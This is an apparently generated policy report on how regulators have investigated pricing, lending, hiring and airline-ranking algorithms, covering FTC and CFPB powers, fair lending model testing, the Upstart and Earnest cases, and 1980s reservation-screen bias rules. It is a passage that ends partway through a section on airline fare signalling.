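# What consumer protection and competition regulators learned from policing algorithms

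## The agencies, their legal powers and the algorithms they police

Competition, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law all govern how companies decide what to charge people, what to show them, and whether to lend to them or hire them. When legislators wrote most of these laws, people made each of these decisions, as when a loan officer turned down an applicant or two sales managers agreed on a price. Since the 1970s, software has taken over much of this work. In this report, an algorithm is any software that sets a price, ranks options, chooses who sees an ad or scores a person. Legislators have passed some new laws in response, but agencies have mostly had to apply the old ones to the new systems, with whatever evidence they could get.

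### Who the agencies are

Four kinds of agency police algorithms. Competition authorities protect rivalry between firms by pursuing cartels, challenging harmful mergers and restraining companies that hold too much market power. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, is a competition authority that also enforces the EU's newer rules for the largest digital platforms. Consumer protection agencies protect individual buyers, whom companies can mislead even in a competitive market.

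*Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a background note from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts 16 member jurisdictions where a single authority handles both consumer protection and competition. The American example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914. It polices most US companies, but not banks. The British example is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Until April 2025 the CMA had to take consumer cases to court. It can now fine a trader up to £300,000 or 10% of annual turnover without going to court, according to Mondaq's *CMA opens first consumer law investigations under new DMCC enforcement powers*.

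Financial supervisors oversee lenders and similar firms. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises companies that offer mortgages, student loans and other financial products to the public. Civil rights enforcers apply anti-discrimination laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), for example, enforces them in employment and works largely from complaints by workers and applicants.

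What an agency does depends a good deal on how far politicians can steer it. Until June 2026 the president could remove an FTC commissioner only for cause, but the Supreme Court then held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that he may remove one at will. By August the FTC had two members, both Republican (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

### Four ways of acting

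Agencies most often police algorithms by suing after the harm. An investigation starts when someone complains, or when a journalist or the agency's own staff notice something. If the FTC then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can bring a case before its own administrative judge or, for some remedies, go straight to a federal court. Before bringing a case, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which can require a company to hand over documents and physical things, give testimony, and write reports or answer questions (FTC, 2025). An ordinary subpoena cannot require written answers, which may be the most useful evidence about software because a company's existing documents often do not explain how its system works. But investigators arrive when the conduct is already under way, the company can petition the Commission to narrow the demand, and only a court can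 force a company that still refuses to comply. The OECD note reports a growing view among regulators that competition cases brought after the harm may be too slow for digital markets.

An agency can also demand information without accusing anyone. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order a company to answer specific questions about its business, conduct and practices. It can use these orders purely to study an industry, and it can publish parts of what it learns. If a company ignores the order and still has not responded thirty days after a notice of default, it faces a penalty for each further day. The answers are the company's own account of its business at one moment, and they cover only what the agency knew to ask about.

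Britain's CMA can fine companies for not answering its information notices. It sent 46 of these notices in its first year under the new regime, according to its *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026). Its first fine, of £473,000, went to Euro Car Parks for failing to respond to one. The law firm CMS's *Car park operator gets a ticket* points out that, as far as outsiders could tell, the CMA had not opened an investigation into whether the company had broken consumer law. Euro Car Parks appealed, which suspended the fine.

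Supervision is regular examination of a firm by a regulator, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. Examiners can read internal files, question staff and return to check whether the firm fixed the problems they found, often before any customer has complained. American lending is the main example, and examiners there have gained access to credit models that no outsider could inspect. But supervision lasts only as long as the agency chooses to examine. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reports that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases after announcing new priorities. The CFPB has opened one new case since, compared with between 8 and 56 a year before. Its staff shrank by almost 40% in eighteen months.

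The newest approach applies standing rules to named firms. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission designates very large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must then follow a fixed list of duties, such as not favouring their own products in rankings. The Commission does not have to prove in each case that the firm dominates a market or that its conduct did damage. It sees the firm's compliance reports and can press for changes before harm spreads, but only on matters the list covers. Some recent laws go further and give regulators access to data and systems.

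All four depend on two methods of finding out what an algorithm does. Outside testing means studying a system only through the inputs and outputs available to users or the public. Anyone can do it, and the company need not know. According to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026), the CMA's first consumer cases came out of its use of AI agents to monitor what online shoppers encounter, at a scale that staff could hardly manage by hand. Inside access means access to the code, the data, the logs, the company's internal experiments or the people who built the system. Outside testing can establish that two people got different prices, but an agency generally needs inside access to learn why.

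### What an agency has to prove

The main test in US consumer protection law is whether a practice is unfair or deceptive. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Congress wrote the unfairness test into statute in 1994, after the FTC had interpreted "unfair" more broadly than legislators liked. Neither test requires the agency to show that anyone meant to do wrong, which is a large part of why consumer law adapts to software fairly easily.

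British law forbids similar conduct. The CMA's biggest consumer settlement in its first year concerned "drip pricing", where a seller shows a low price and adds unavoidable charges later. Two driving schools belonging to the AA admitted it and agreed to refund more than £760,000 to learner drivers, and their owner paid a fine of £4.2 million.

Price-fixing law requires an agreement between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law requires an agreement or concerted practice. Two petrol stations that agree to charge the same price break the law, and in the United States their managers may go to prison. It is legal for each station to watch the other's sign and raise its own price to match, even though drivers pay the same high price either way. Courts drew the line at agreement because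 they could hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices.

A company can break competition law on its own by abusing a dominant position, for instance by using it to shut out rivals. Dominance itself is lawful. The American equivalent is called monopolisation, and the details differ. Italy's competition authority, for example, found that Amazon had used its strength as a marketplace to push sellers towards its own warehouse and delivery service, with eligibility for the Prime label among the rewards. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in 2023 over a similar link between Prime and its logistics service. An agency bringing such a case usually has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and then show the effect on competitors, which requires economists and takes years.

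Anti-discrimination law has had two tests. Disparate treatment means that a company treated people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, and it requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means that a rule or model harms a protected group more than others without sufficient business justification, whatever the intent. The Supreme Court established disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about hiring requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

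The federal government has largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department called the EEOC's guidelines on it unconstitutional. A CFPB rule removing it from credit regulation took effect in July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, and the FTC gave it up in August. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so a firm can protect itself only by balancing its results by race, which is itself discrimination. It adds that judges are practised at spotting neutral excuses for racist decisions.

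Rohit Chopra, a former commissioner whose view the statement attacks, had argued that direct evidence of racist intent is hard to find and that disparate impact uncovers what would otherwise stay hidden. His argument seems stronger than the statement's when applied to software. Looking for an excuse assumes that someone has a motive to hide, but a credit model can learn from old loan records to mark down certain neighbourhoods without anyone at the lender wanting that or knowing about it. Berry notes that the disparate impact test remains in the employment statute, which no agency or president can repeal. Two organisations also sued over the CFPB's rule in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

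### Consent orders

Most companies facing an FTC complaint settle by consent order. The company accepts a binding order without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The Commission publishes the proposed terms for thirty days of public comment, then decides whether to make them final. These orders commonly last twenty years. Besides forbidding the conduct, they may require the company to keep records, report to the agency and hire an independent firm to check its compliance.

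The order matters so much because a first violation of the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices usually carries no civil penalty. A company can face penalties once it breaks an order, breaks a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does what the Commission has already condemned in a litigated case against another party. If a company breaks its order, the government sues in federal district court, where a judge can impose a penalty for each violation and issue further injunctions. When a company has millions of users, the number of violations can be very large, at least in theory.

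However, an agency may later change an order it no longer supports. When the FTC abandoned disparate impact, it also revisited earlier settlements that had relied on disparate impact statistics, and agreed to change some of the compliance duties of two car dealership groups and one individual. Both commissioners voted in favour.

### A shop whose software sets the prices

Suppose an online garden tool shop rents its pricing software from a vendor. Every hour the software checks competitors' prices and each visitor's past clicks, then sets the price it predicts will earn the most. Nobody at the shop approves individual prices. Over one spring the price of a lawnmower rises by a fifth, both there and at two rival shops. A customer then learns that her neighbour paid $30 less for the same machine on the same afternoon.

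It is hard to say who decided this, because the owner asked for more profit, the vendor wrote the program, and the program found a pattern in the data. The FTC would not have to settle that question under consumer law. It would need to show only that the shop misled reasonable customers or injured them unfairly. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes the agency's August 2026 proposal to treat undisclosed individual pricing this way.

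Price-fixing law works much less well. If each shop's program only reacts to the prices on its rivals' websites, there may be no agreement. If all three rent the same program and the vendor pools their confidential data, a lawyer can argue that they agreed through the vendor. The law on dominance does not help, since none of the garden shops is dominant. If the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers, nobody intended it, and the federal statutes that have recognised disparate impact cover particular fields such as jobs and housing, not the sale of lawnmowers.

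Evidence is also hard to gather, because each price existed for one visitor for an hour or less. Investigators can invent shoppers with different browsing histories and compare the prices they see, which would show that prices vary but probably not which data made them vary. The logs might reveal which data did, if the shop or the vendor kept them. The shop does not record anyone's race, so an analyst would have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, a method that the FTC's statement criticises for its error rates among minorities. The OECD note observes that when every customer may face a different offer, it is hard to judge the practice against one representative "reasonable consumer".

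By the time of a trial, the software will have changed. If the vendor retrains it monthly and the case takes three years, it will have been updated about thirty-six times between charging the customer and the judge's ruling. The shop may also have switched vendors. Experts would need an archived copy of the old version and the data it was using, and a judge who wanted to stop the practice would have to describe it in words that still applied after the next update. Three years is a realistic estimate, since the 2023 suit against Amazon was still going in May 2026.

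The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models raise the same problems with much larger systems. Their models change every few months and respond differently to each user, and most information about their training and internal tests stays inside the company. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, argue that without agencies' investigative powers the government would have to rely on sources such as whistleblowers, who risk their careers by speaking. They also expected budgets, changes of political leadership and sceptical courts to hold agencies back, and the CFPB's last two years support at least their point about political leadership. The agencies' fifty-year record therefore gives some evidence of what a regulator with these powers can find out about AI companies, and of how it fails. That record is an imperfect guide because the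 legal tests were designed around buyers, competitors, borrowers and job applicants. Someone whose hospital goes offline because a criminal used an AI model to attack it may never have dealt with the model's developer.

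## Regular examination of credit models and complaint-based policing of hiring, 1974 to 2026

In the early 1970s American lenders often refused a married woman a loan unless her husband signed for it. Congress banned that in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 it extended the act to race, national origin, religion and age. A 1975 law also required mortgage lenders to report and publish data on their loans so that regulators could look for patterns.

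In the same years lenders were replacing loan officers' judgement with scoring models, which in their simplest form give an applicant points for facts such as past late payments and approve everyone above a cut-off. This made one part of the examiners' work easier, because they could read a formula's inputs and weights, whereas a prejudiced loan officer leaves little evidence. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax notes that by 2009 the federal banking agencies' joint instructions to examiners classed the use of a prohibited characteristic in a scoring system as overt discrimination. Examiners could also look for disparate impact. Those who found a weakness usually told the lender privately to fix it, and the agency could open an enforcement case if the lender did not.

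Because examinations are confidential, outsiders knew little about how lenders prepared for them. To find out, Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, consultants and regulators from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Every interviewee from a lender covered by the law described a team responsible for fair lending. Lenders' procedures differed considerably in detail but shared most of the following steps.

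### How lenders test a scoring model

A lender first rates a model's risk. It runs the full set of tests on models that approve or price loans, and fewer on models that affect customers less directly.

Staff then review the inputs. A lender may not use race or a close proxy for it, meaning an input that helps the model only or mainly because it tracks race. Some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, and staff also measure how strongly each input correlates with a protected characteristic. Checking inputs one at a time works less well for machine learning models, which can combine several inputs that don't individually track race into something that does.

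A lender has to know its applicants' race to compare outcomes by race, but outside mortgage lending it usually does not have that information. Most lenders estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on an applicant's surname and address. Suppose that 40% of Americans with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the applicant is twice as likely to be Black as white. One version of the method then counts this person as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one.

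In 2014, a CFPB paper encouraged lenders to adopt Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Others later used it to check Meta's ads. BISG is too unreliable for Native American and multiracial applicants, whom testers often leave out. According to Black and colleagues, it has also given lenders a reason not to ask applicants about their race, even where they could.

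With these estimates the lender can calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by the approval rate of the comparison group. If a lender approves 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Under the EEOC's rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, and some testers of credit models use 0.90.

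With only 50 applicants in each group, a gap of ten percentage points is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. With 1,000 in each group it is nearly five standard errors, and testers usually want at least two. The ratio looks much milder when it compares refusals instead of approvals. The same lender refuses 70% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones, a ratio of 1.17. For interest rates, testers divide the gap between the two groups' average rates by the standard deviation of everyone's rates. Averages of 21% and 20%, with a standard deviation of five points, give 0.2.

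A low ratio does not prove a violation. Under the disparate impact test, the lender can answer that its model serves a legitimate need, such as predicting who will repay. The question is then whether another model would meet that need with a smaller disparity. Lenders traditionally looked for such a model by removing one input at a time, retraining, and checking whether the disparity shrank. This works for a formula with a dozen inputs, but in a large machine learning model the remaining inputs can often make up for the missing one. A few lenders now train thousands of candidate models and pick the least discriminatory one that performs within 1% or 2% of the original.

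### Why lenders test, and what examinations have not changed

Most interviewees said they did this work because of examiners. A lawyer at one lender said it looked for less discriminatory models "more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Fair lending teams also used news of other firms' settlements to argue for higher standards at their own. One consultant had seen no regular bias testing among insurers and expected none until the law required it. Testing without a legal duty may even increase a company's legal risk, since the results could help someone sue it.

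These interviews are limited evidence because the researchers found people partly through their own contacts, spoke to nobody at smaller lenders or state regulators, and relied on what people told them. Employees whose job is to satisfy examiners may also overrate examiners' importance. Still, every covered lender in the study had a fair lending team, while earlier research found that companies outside these laws often had nobody doing comparable work.

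Examinations have been better at making lenders test their models than at making them replace the bad ones. Regulators never specified which measure of disparity to use, how large a disparity was too large, or how much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce it. One lender compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treats a match as sufficient justification. Another often skips the statistical tests when a model relies on ordinary credit data, because its lawyers are confident they could defend the model. Several lenders test only for race and sex, because examiners have not asked for more.

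The fair lending team usually has only an advisory role. If it finds a less discriminatory model, business managers may decide that switching would cost too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Some modellers reject any alternative that is even slightly less accurate, and one consultant had heard them defend a difference of one millionth on a standard accuracy measure. Another consultant pointed out that some of these lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, so it is hard to believe that they cannot tolerate a much smaller loss. Some fair lending staff resorted to asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

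Many lenders also use outdated methods, partly because they fear legal liability. Using race to make a decision is disparate treatment, so lenders keep data on race away from the people who build the models. One engineer described a lender where the builders were told that their model had failed and that they had to change it, but could not see the results they needed to fix it. Another lender lets its builders run an automatic bias check, but limits the number of runs so that nobody can work out applicants' race by trial and error. Researchers have developed better ways to reduce disparities, but most of these methods use race during training, and few lenders will risk that without a regulator's explicit approval.

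Much of the remaining effort goes into memos that explain to examiners why the lender kept a model despite its disparity. The vagueness did leave some lenders free to try better methods, which a detailed rulebook might have prevented. One interviewee who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer doubted that any two institutions did the testing exactly the same way.

### Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest

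Three investigations between 2019 and 2025 became public, and they show more of the evidence than a confidential examination does.

The Apple Card case began in 2019, when couples who shared their finances complained that the husband had received a much higher credit limit than the wife. New York's Department of Financial Services, which the state has since chosen to oversee AI developers too, could demand the underwriting data because Goldman Sachs issued the card through a bank with a New York charter. The department collected records for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, as Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, according to FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination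 Claims*. Linda Lacewell, the head of the department, said in a statement quoted by Banking Dive that someone who only uses a spouse's accounts may wrongly assume that the two have the same credit profile.

So the couples had probably seen real differences in their limits but misjudged the cause, and it took inside access to show that. But comparing men and women with similar credit records cannot show whether past inequality left many wives with thinner records. The department knew this, and Warwick's *Apple Card investigation finds no evidence of gender bias* quotes its warning that lenders' data can perpetuate biased outcomes. The department found no violation but criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

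Upstart, an online lending platform, used information about applicants' education to predict whether they would repay. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' average test scores and adjusted how its model treated colleges where most students belonged to one minority. Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, rather than an agency, then appointed Relman Colfax to monitor the model and publish reports.

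The monitors found no single input acting as a close proxy for race, sex or age, but they did find a disparity in approvals for Black applicants, with a ratio below 0.90. They measured the disparity without adjusting for creditworthiness because an input can be legitimate and still have a less discriminatory substitute. New York, by contrast, compared men and women with equivalent credit.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two such substitutes. The milder one had an error score 4.8 points worse than the existing model's, within the 10 points that the monitors attributed to ordinary uncertainty, and predicted defaults equally well. It improved the ratio for Black applicants, and 3.7% more applicants would have accepted loans, earning Upstart more fees. But the expected profit of the banks and investors who funded the loans would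 have fallen by 3.6%. The stronger substitute brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90, but its error score was 15.3 points worse and expected profit would have fallen by 12.2%. Both profit figures were calculated as if the existing model's predictions were exactly right, although the monitors found that it overestimated defaults.

They would probably have recommended the milder model. But Upstart updated the model they were studying before they finished, so they could only recommend that it apply their method to later versions. Upstart adopted nearly everything they suggested except the allowance for uncertainty. It wanted to compare two models' accuracy directly, arguing that the investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy.

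Upstart had a point about statistics, because testing both models on the same loans is the usual way to learn which is more accurate, but the monitors were asking whether the difference would matter in practice. In one test, a less discriminatory model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period that had supplied its training data but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The monitors treated this result cautiously because some information from the later loans had influenced that model's design. A lender builds its existing model to be as accurate as possible, so nearly any alternative will score a little lower. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that lenders will rarely if ever adopt an alternative if they may reject it for any loss of accuracy at all. The monitors had seen the model and its data but had no power to issue orders,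 and the two sides ended without agreement.

A lender that refuses credit must also tell the applicant the specific reasons, whether or not examiners are involved. In May 2022 the CFPB issued a circular, a policy statement for agencies that enforce consumer finance law, about models too complex to explain. According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), the agency's position was that lenders who cannot say why their model refused someone may break the law by using it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not pick a reason from the agency's sample checklist if it was not the real one. For example, BH Law PLLC explains that if a model refused someone because of her profession, telling her that her projected income was insufficient would probably not be specific enough. The CFPB withdrew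 the 2022 circular in May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give reasons is in the statute and still applies.

Two months later Massachusetts enforced that duty against Earnest, a student lender. According to the state, employees who refused a loan had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of the menu omitted educational factors that had lowered applicants' scores. Sometimes the software produced no reason, and an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had refused the loan. Relying partly on internal chat messages, the state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. It alleged that until 2017 Earnest had scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest had designed a later model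 partly to imitate its staff's inconsistent decisions. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, requires the company to stop using college default rates and school rankings. Earnest must test its models every year and keep an inventory that includes each model's training data, parameters and dates of use. Investigators should therefore be able to establish later which version was used to refuse a particular applicant. Earnest must also keep the inputs and prediction for each application, and the state can ask for the raw data.

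### Hiring

Employment law has recognised disparate impact for longer than credit law has, but it has no examiners. The EEOC depends on complaints, which it investigates before either suing or giving the complainant a notice that allows a private lawsuit, as Black and colleagues explain. This is a poor way to find faults in software, because an applicant who receives a standard rejection an hour after applying has little basis for a complaint. She does not know whether a program scored her, who made it or how other applicants fared. A bank, by contrast, has to be ready to explain its model to an examiner even if nobody has complained.

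New York City instead chose to regulate hiring tools through public disclosure. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, including adverse impact ratios by sex and race, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and go on using the tool.

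*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for compliance and found published audits at 18 and notices to candidates at 13. Nearly all of the audits reported ratios above 0.80. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. Employers with bad results also have a reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published ratios are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

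Black and colleagues, reviewing this and similar research, refer to the law's "lack of efficacy". The auditors do work similar to what lenders do, but no official routinely checks an employer's files to see which tools it uses.

### The retreat since 2025

In 2024 the CFPB was still concentrating its fair lending work on mortgages, small business loans and automated credit card decisions. It settled three public cases that year and referred four to the Justice Department, according to Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* (2026). In a 2025 memo, the CFPB said it would no longer pursue redlining or bias cases on statistical evidence alone. Disparate impact is almost always shown through statistics, so the memo all but ended examinations for it, months before any rule changed. The agency also cut its technical staff and closed most of its open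 examinations.

The CFPB formalised the change in April 2026, when it amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule, which took effect on July 21, removed disparate impact liability, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and put new conditions on special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

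The CFPB bases its case mainly on the statute's wording. Congress forbade discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the agency reads those words as referring to a lender's reasons, not to effects (KPMG, 2026). The agency also points out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every anti-discrimination law (Winthrop & Weinstine, 2026). The Court has accepted them in employment and housing, where it relied on statutory language about effects that the credit statute lacks.

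Opponents answer that courts have consistently read the credit statute to cover disparate impact, and that when Congress widened it in 1976, a Senate committee report endorsed the approach of *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule severely weakens the agency's fair lending enforcement. Courts do not have to accept the agency's reading, and the textual argument is serious enough that they could rule either way.

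The interviews with lenders do not fit the claim that disparate impact forces companies to balance their results by race. Lenders regularly kept models with known disparities and wrote memos justifying them, and some refused to give up any accuracy to reduce the disparities. The interviews do support a narrower complaint, that lenders were unsure how to reduce a disparity without taking race into account and that regulators never told them how. Clearer guidance could have resolved much of that uncertainty while keeping the disparate impact test.

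For the same reason, the rule may change fewer models than its opponents fear. The larger loss is probably routine testing, which interviewees said their employers did because of examiners. The interviews predate the rule, so they cannot show whether lenders have stopped testing. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and states can still enforce their own laws. Earnest, for example, must keep reporting to Massachusetts until about 2029.

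## Airline reservation screens and the first price-fixing software, 1984 to 2016

While examiners were learning to read lenders' scoring formulas, U.S. airline regulators had to deal with a program that ranked flights. In the mid-1970s, the airlines discussed building a shared computer system that travel agents could use to book seats. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) recounts that United and American, which had the best internal reservation systems, pulled out and each built its own. United's was Apollo and American's was Sabre. Both also listed other airlines' flights, because agents would have had little use for a terminal that showed only one carrier, and both charged those airlines for the listing.

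### How the screens favoured their owners

By the mid-1980s, travel agencies using Sabre had 43% of the industry's revenue and those using Apollo had another 27%, according to the Seventh Circuit in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), an appeal over the rules that followed. Few agencies had more than one system. The screen showed eight flights at a time, and the agent had to press a button to see more.

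The court used an invented example to explain one way of biasing the list. Frontier has a flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has an identical one at 12:25. A customer asks to leave around noon. United's system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's as though it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The screen still shows the true departure times, so an alert agent isn't misled. But many customers don't care about half an hour, and a few such penalties could push a better flight off the first screen.

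*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) reports that American Airlines staff called their work on ranking flights "screen science". They had noticed that travel agents tended to choose the first flight listed even when it was not the best one. The staff could then choose ranking criteria that matched features of American's own flights, such as its connecting airports, and so favour the airline without penalising any competitor by name.

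Travel agents and rival airlines complained to Congress, which in 1982 had the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airlines' regulator, investigate with the Justice Department. The Board could order an airline to file a special report with supporting documents, so it did not have to work out the bias from the screens alone. It sent United an order covering practically every aspect of Apollo, and United sued to block the order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*United Airlines, Inc. v. McKinnon*, 1983). American was more forthcoming, and its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" of Sabre.

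Nobody seriously disputed that the screens were biased, and the argument was about how much the bias mattered. A 1983 analysis for United concluded that the airline earned 13% more revenue from an agency that used Apollo than it would have if the agency had used another airline's system. United later said that only about half of this was extra sales, and that the rest was business it would otherwise have lost to the other airline's biased screen. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986) also concluded that the extra sales were real, but found too little evidence to estimate their size.

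### What the 1984 rules required

The Board issued its rules in July 1984, and they took effect that November. The central provision barred systems from using an airline's identity to choose or rank flights. The rules also required systems to consider a minimum number of connecting airports when listing connections, so that they could not leave out routes through a competitor's hub. System owners had to charge all airlines the same booking fees and share the marketing data their systems generated. A later version of the rules, quoted by Sandvig and colleagues, let anyone request the ranking criteria, the weight of each and the programmers' specifications.

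The Board based the rules on its power to prevent unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition in air travel, a power Congress had modelled on the FTC's. United argued that the Board could use this power only case by case, after a hearing. The court upheld the rules in 1985 and accepted that the Board could ban a display that tended to deceive people, even without proof that it had deceived anyone.

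United and American complied with the ban on discriminatory fees by charging every airline the same fee, which for some was more than triple the old one. Those airlines complained that the reservation systems' owners were still abusing their position in a different way.

The owners also found ways around the display rules. The 1984 version covered only a system's main display, so some owners built biased secondary displays. The Department of Transportation, which had inherited the Board's job, had to persuade the owners to drop these displays, and it banned them in 1992. Ranking rules that favoured one airline without naming it were a harder problem. Examiners who reviewed lenders faced a similar difficulty with inputs that stood in for race.

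The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) describes the clearest example, Apollo. Apollo's displays relied heavily on how close each departure was to the time the traveller had asked for. For a traveller who wants to leave at 9:00, ranking by departure time puts a 9:05 connection that takes six hours above a 9:40 one-stop flight that takes four hours and needs no change of aircraft. Apollo's main American owners, United and US Airways, ran networks built around connections at hubs, while Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express did not. Alaska estimated that it could lose $15 million a year.

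The Department questioned the fairness of these displays in August 1994, but Apollo's operator kept them. Rules addressing the problem took effect only in February 1998 and required each system either to give real weight to total journey time when selecting flights or to rank single-plane flights above connections. Every system also had to offer at least one display that did not automatically prefer connections on a single airline. The Department put off a broader proposal to require that every ranking criterion be rationally related to what travellers want. It had long doubted that there was one best way to order flights, and it did not want to second-guess every choice a system made.

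Companies' own files were still the best evidence of why they wanted a particular criterion. When American asked the Department to make other systems put less weight on journey time, its internal documents showed that journey time tended to push American's flights down the list, which nobody could have learned from a screen. System owners also had advantages unrelated to ranking. GAO reported in 1992 that agents might find it easier and more reliable to book the owner's flights because the owner's internal system and the agents' system shared hardware and software.

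The rules ended in 2004. By then every US airline had sold its stake in the reservation systems, and travellers were buying more tickets on airlines' own websites. The Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) let most of the rules lapse on 31 January and the ban on biased displays on 31 July. The Department found that the systems still had market power over most airlines, and Sabre and Amadeus, another system, had argued that they should be free to sell better display positions. It ended the rules anyway because it judged that competition was reducing that power and that it could still bring individual cases.

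People who study algorithms now sometimes call the Board's inquiry an early algorithm audit. Sandvig, whose lab says on its *Projects* page that it coined the phrase "algorithm auditing", begins the 2014 paper with Sabre, though the paper does not use the term for the Board's inquiry. The comparison makes sense in that officials asked whether a ranking program served its users or its owner, then made rules about its criteria. Sandvig and colleagues modelled their audits on the housing studies of the 1970s, in which matched testers posed as customers, so that outsiders could find bias without a company's help. The Board, by contrast, had complaints, the power to demand documents and an executive who admitted the bias.

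### Proposing a price rise through a database

Airlines also used a shared computer system to set fares. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected their fares and sent them to the whole industry and to the reservation systems. On 21 December 1992 the Justice Department sued ATP and eight airlines under section 1 of the Sherman Act, according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* on the first settlement. The department alleged that the airlines had conspired over fares and that the way they ran the database was itself an unlawful restraint on competition.

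The scheme relied on the first ticket date, the first day an airline would sell a fare. In the petrol station example, a station that raises its price first loses customers until the other follows. An airline could avoid that loss. Suppose two airlines charge $200 on a route and one wants to charge $230. It files a $230 fare that goes on sale in two weeks. Passengers can still buy the $200 fare, but the competitor sees the filing almost at once. If the competitor files $230 with the same date, both fares take effect. If it files $220, the first airline can move to $220 or try again. If the competitor does nothing, the first airline postpones or withdraws the increase without having lost a sale.

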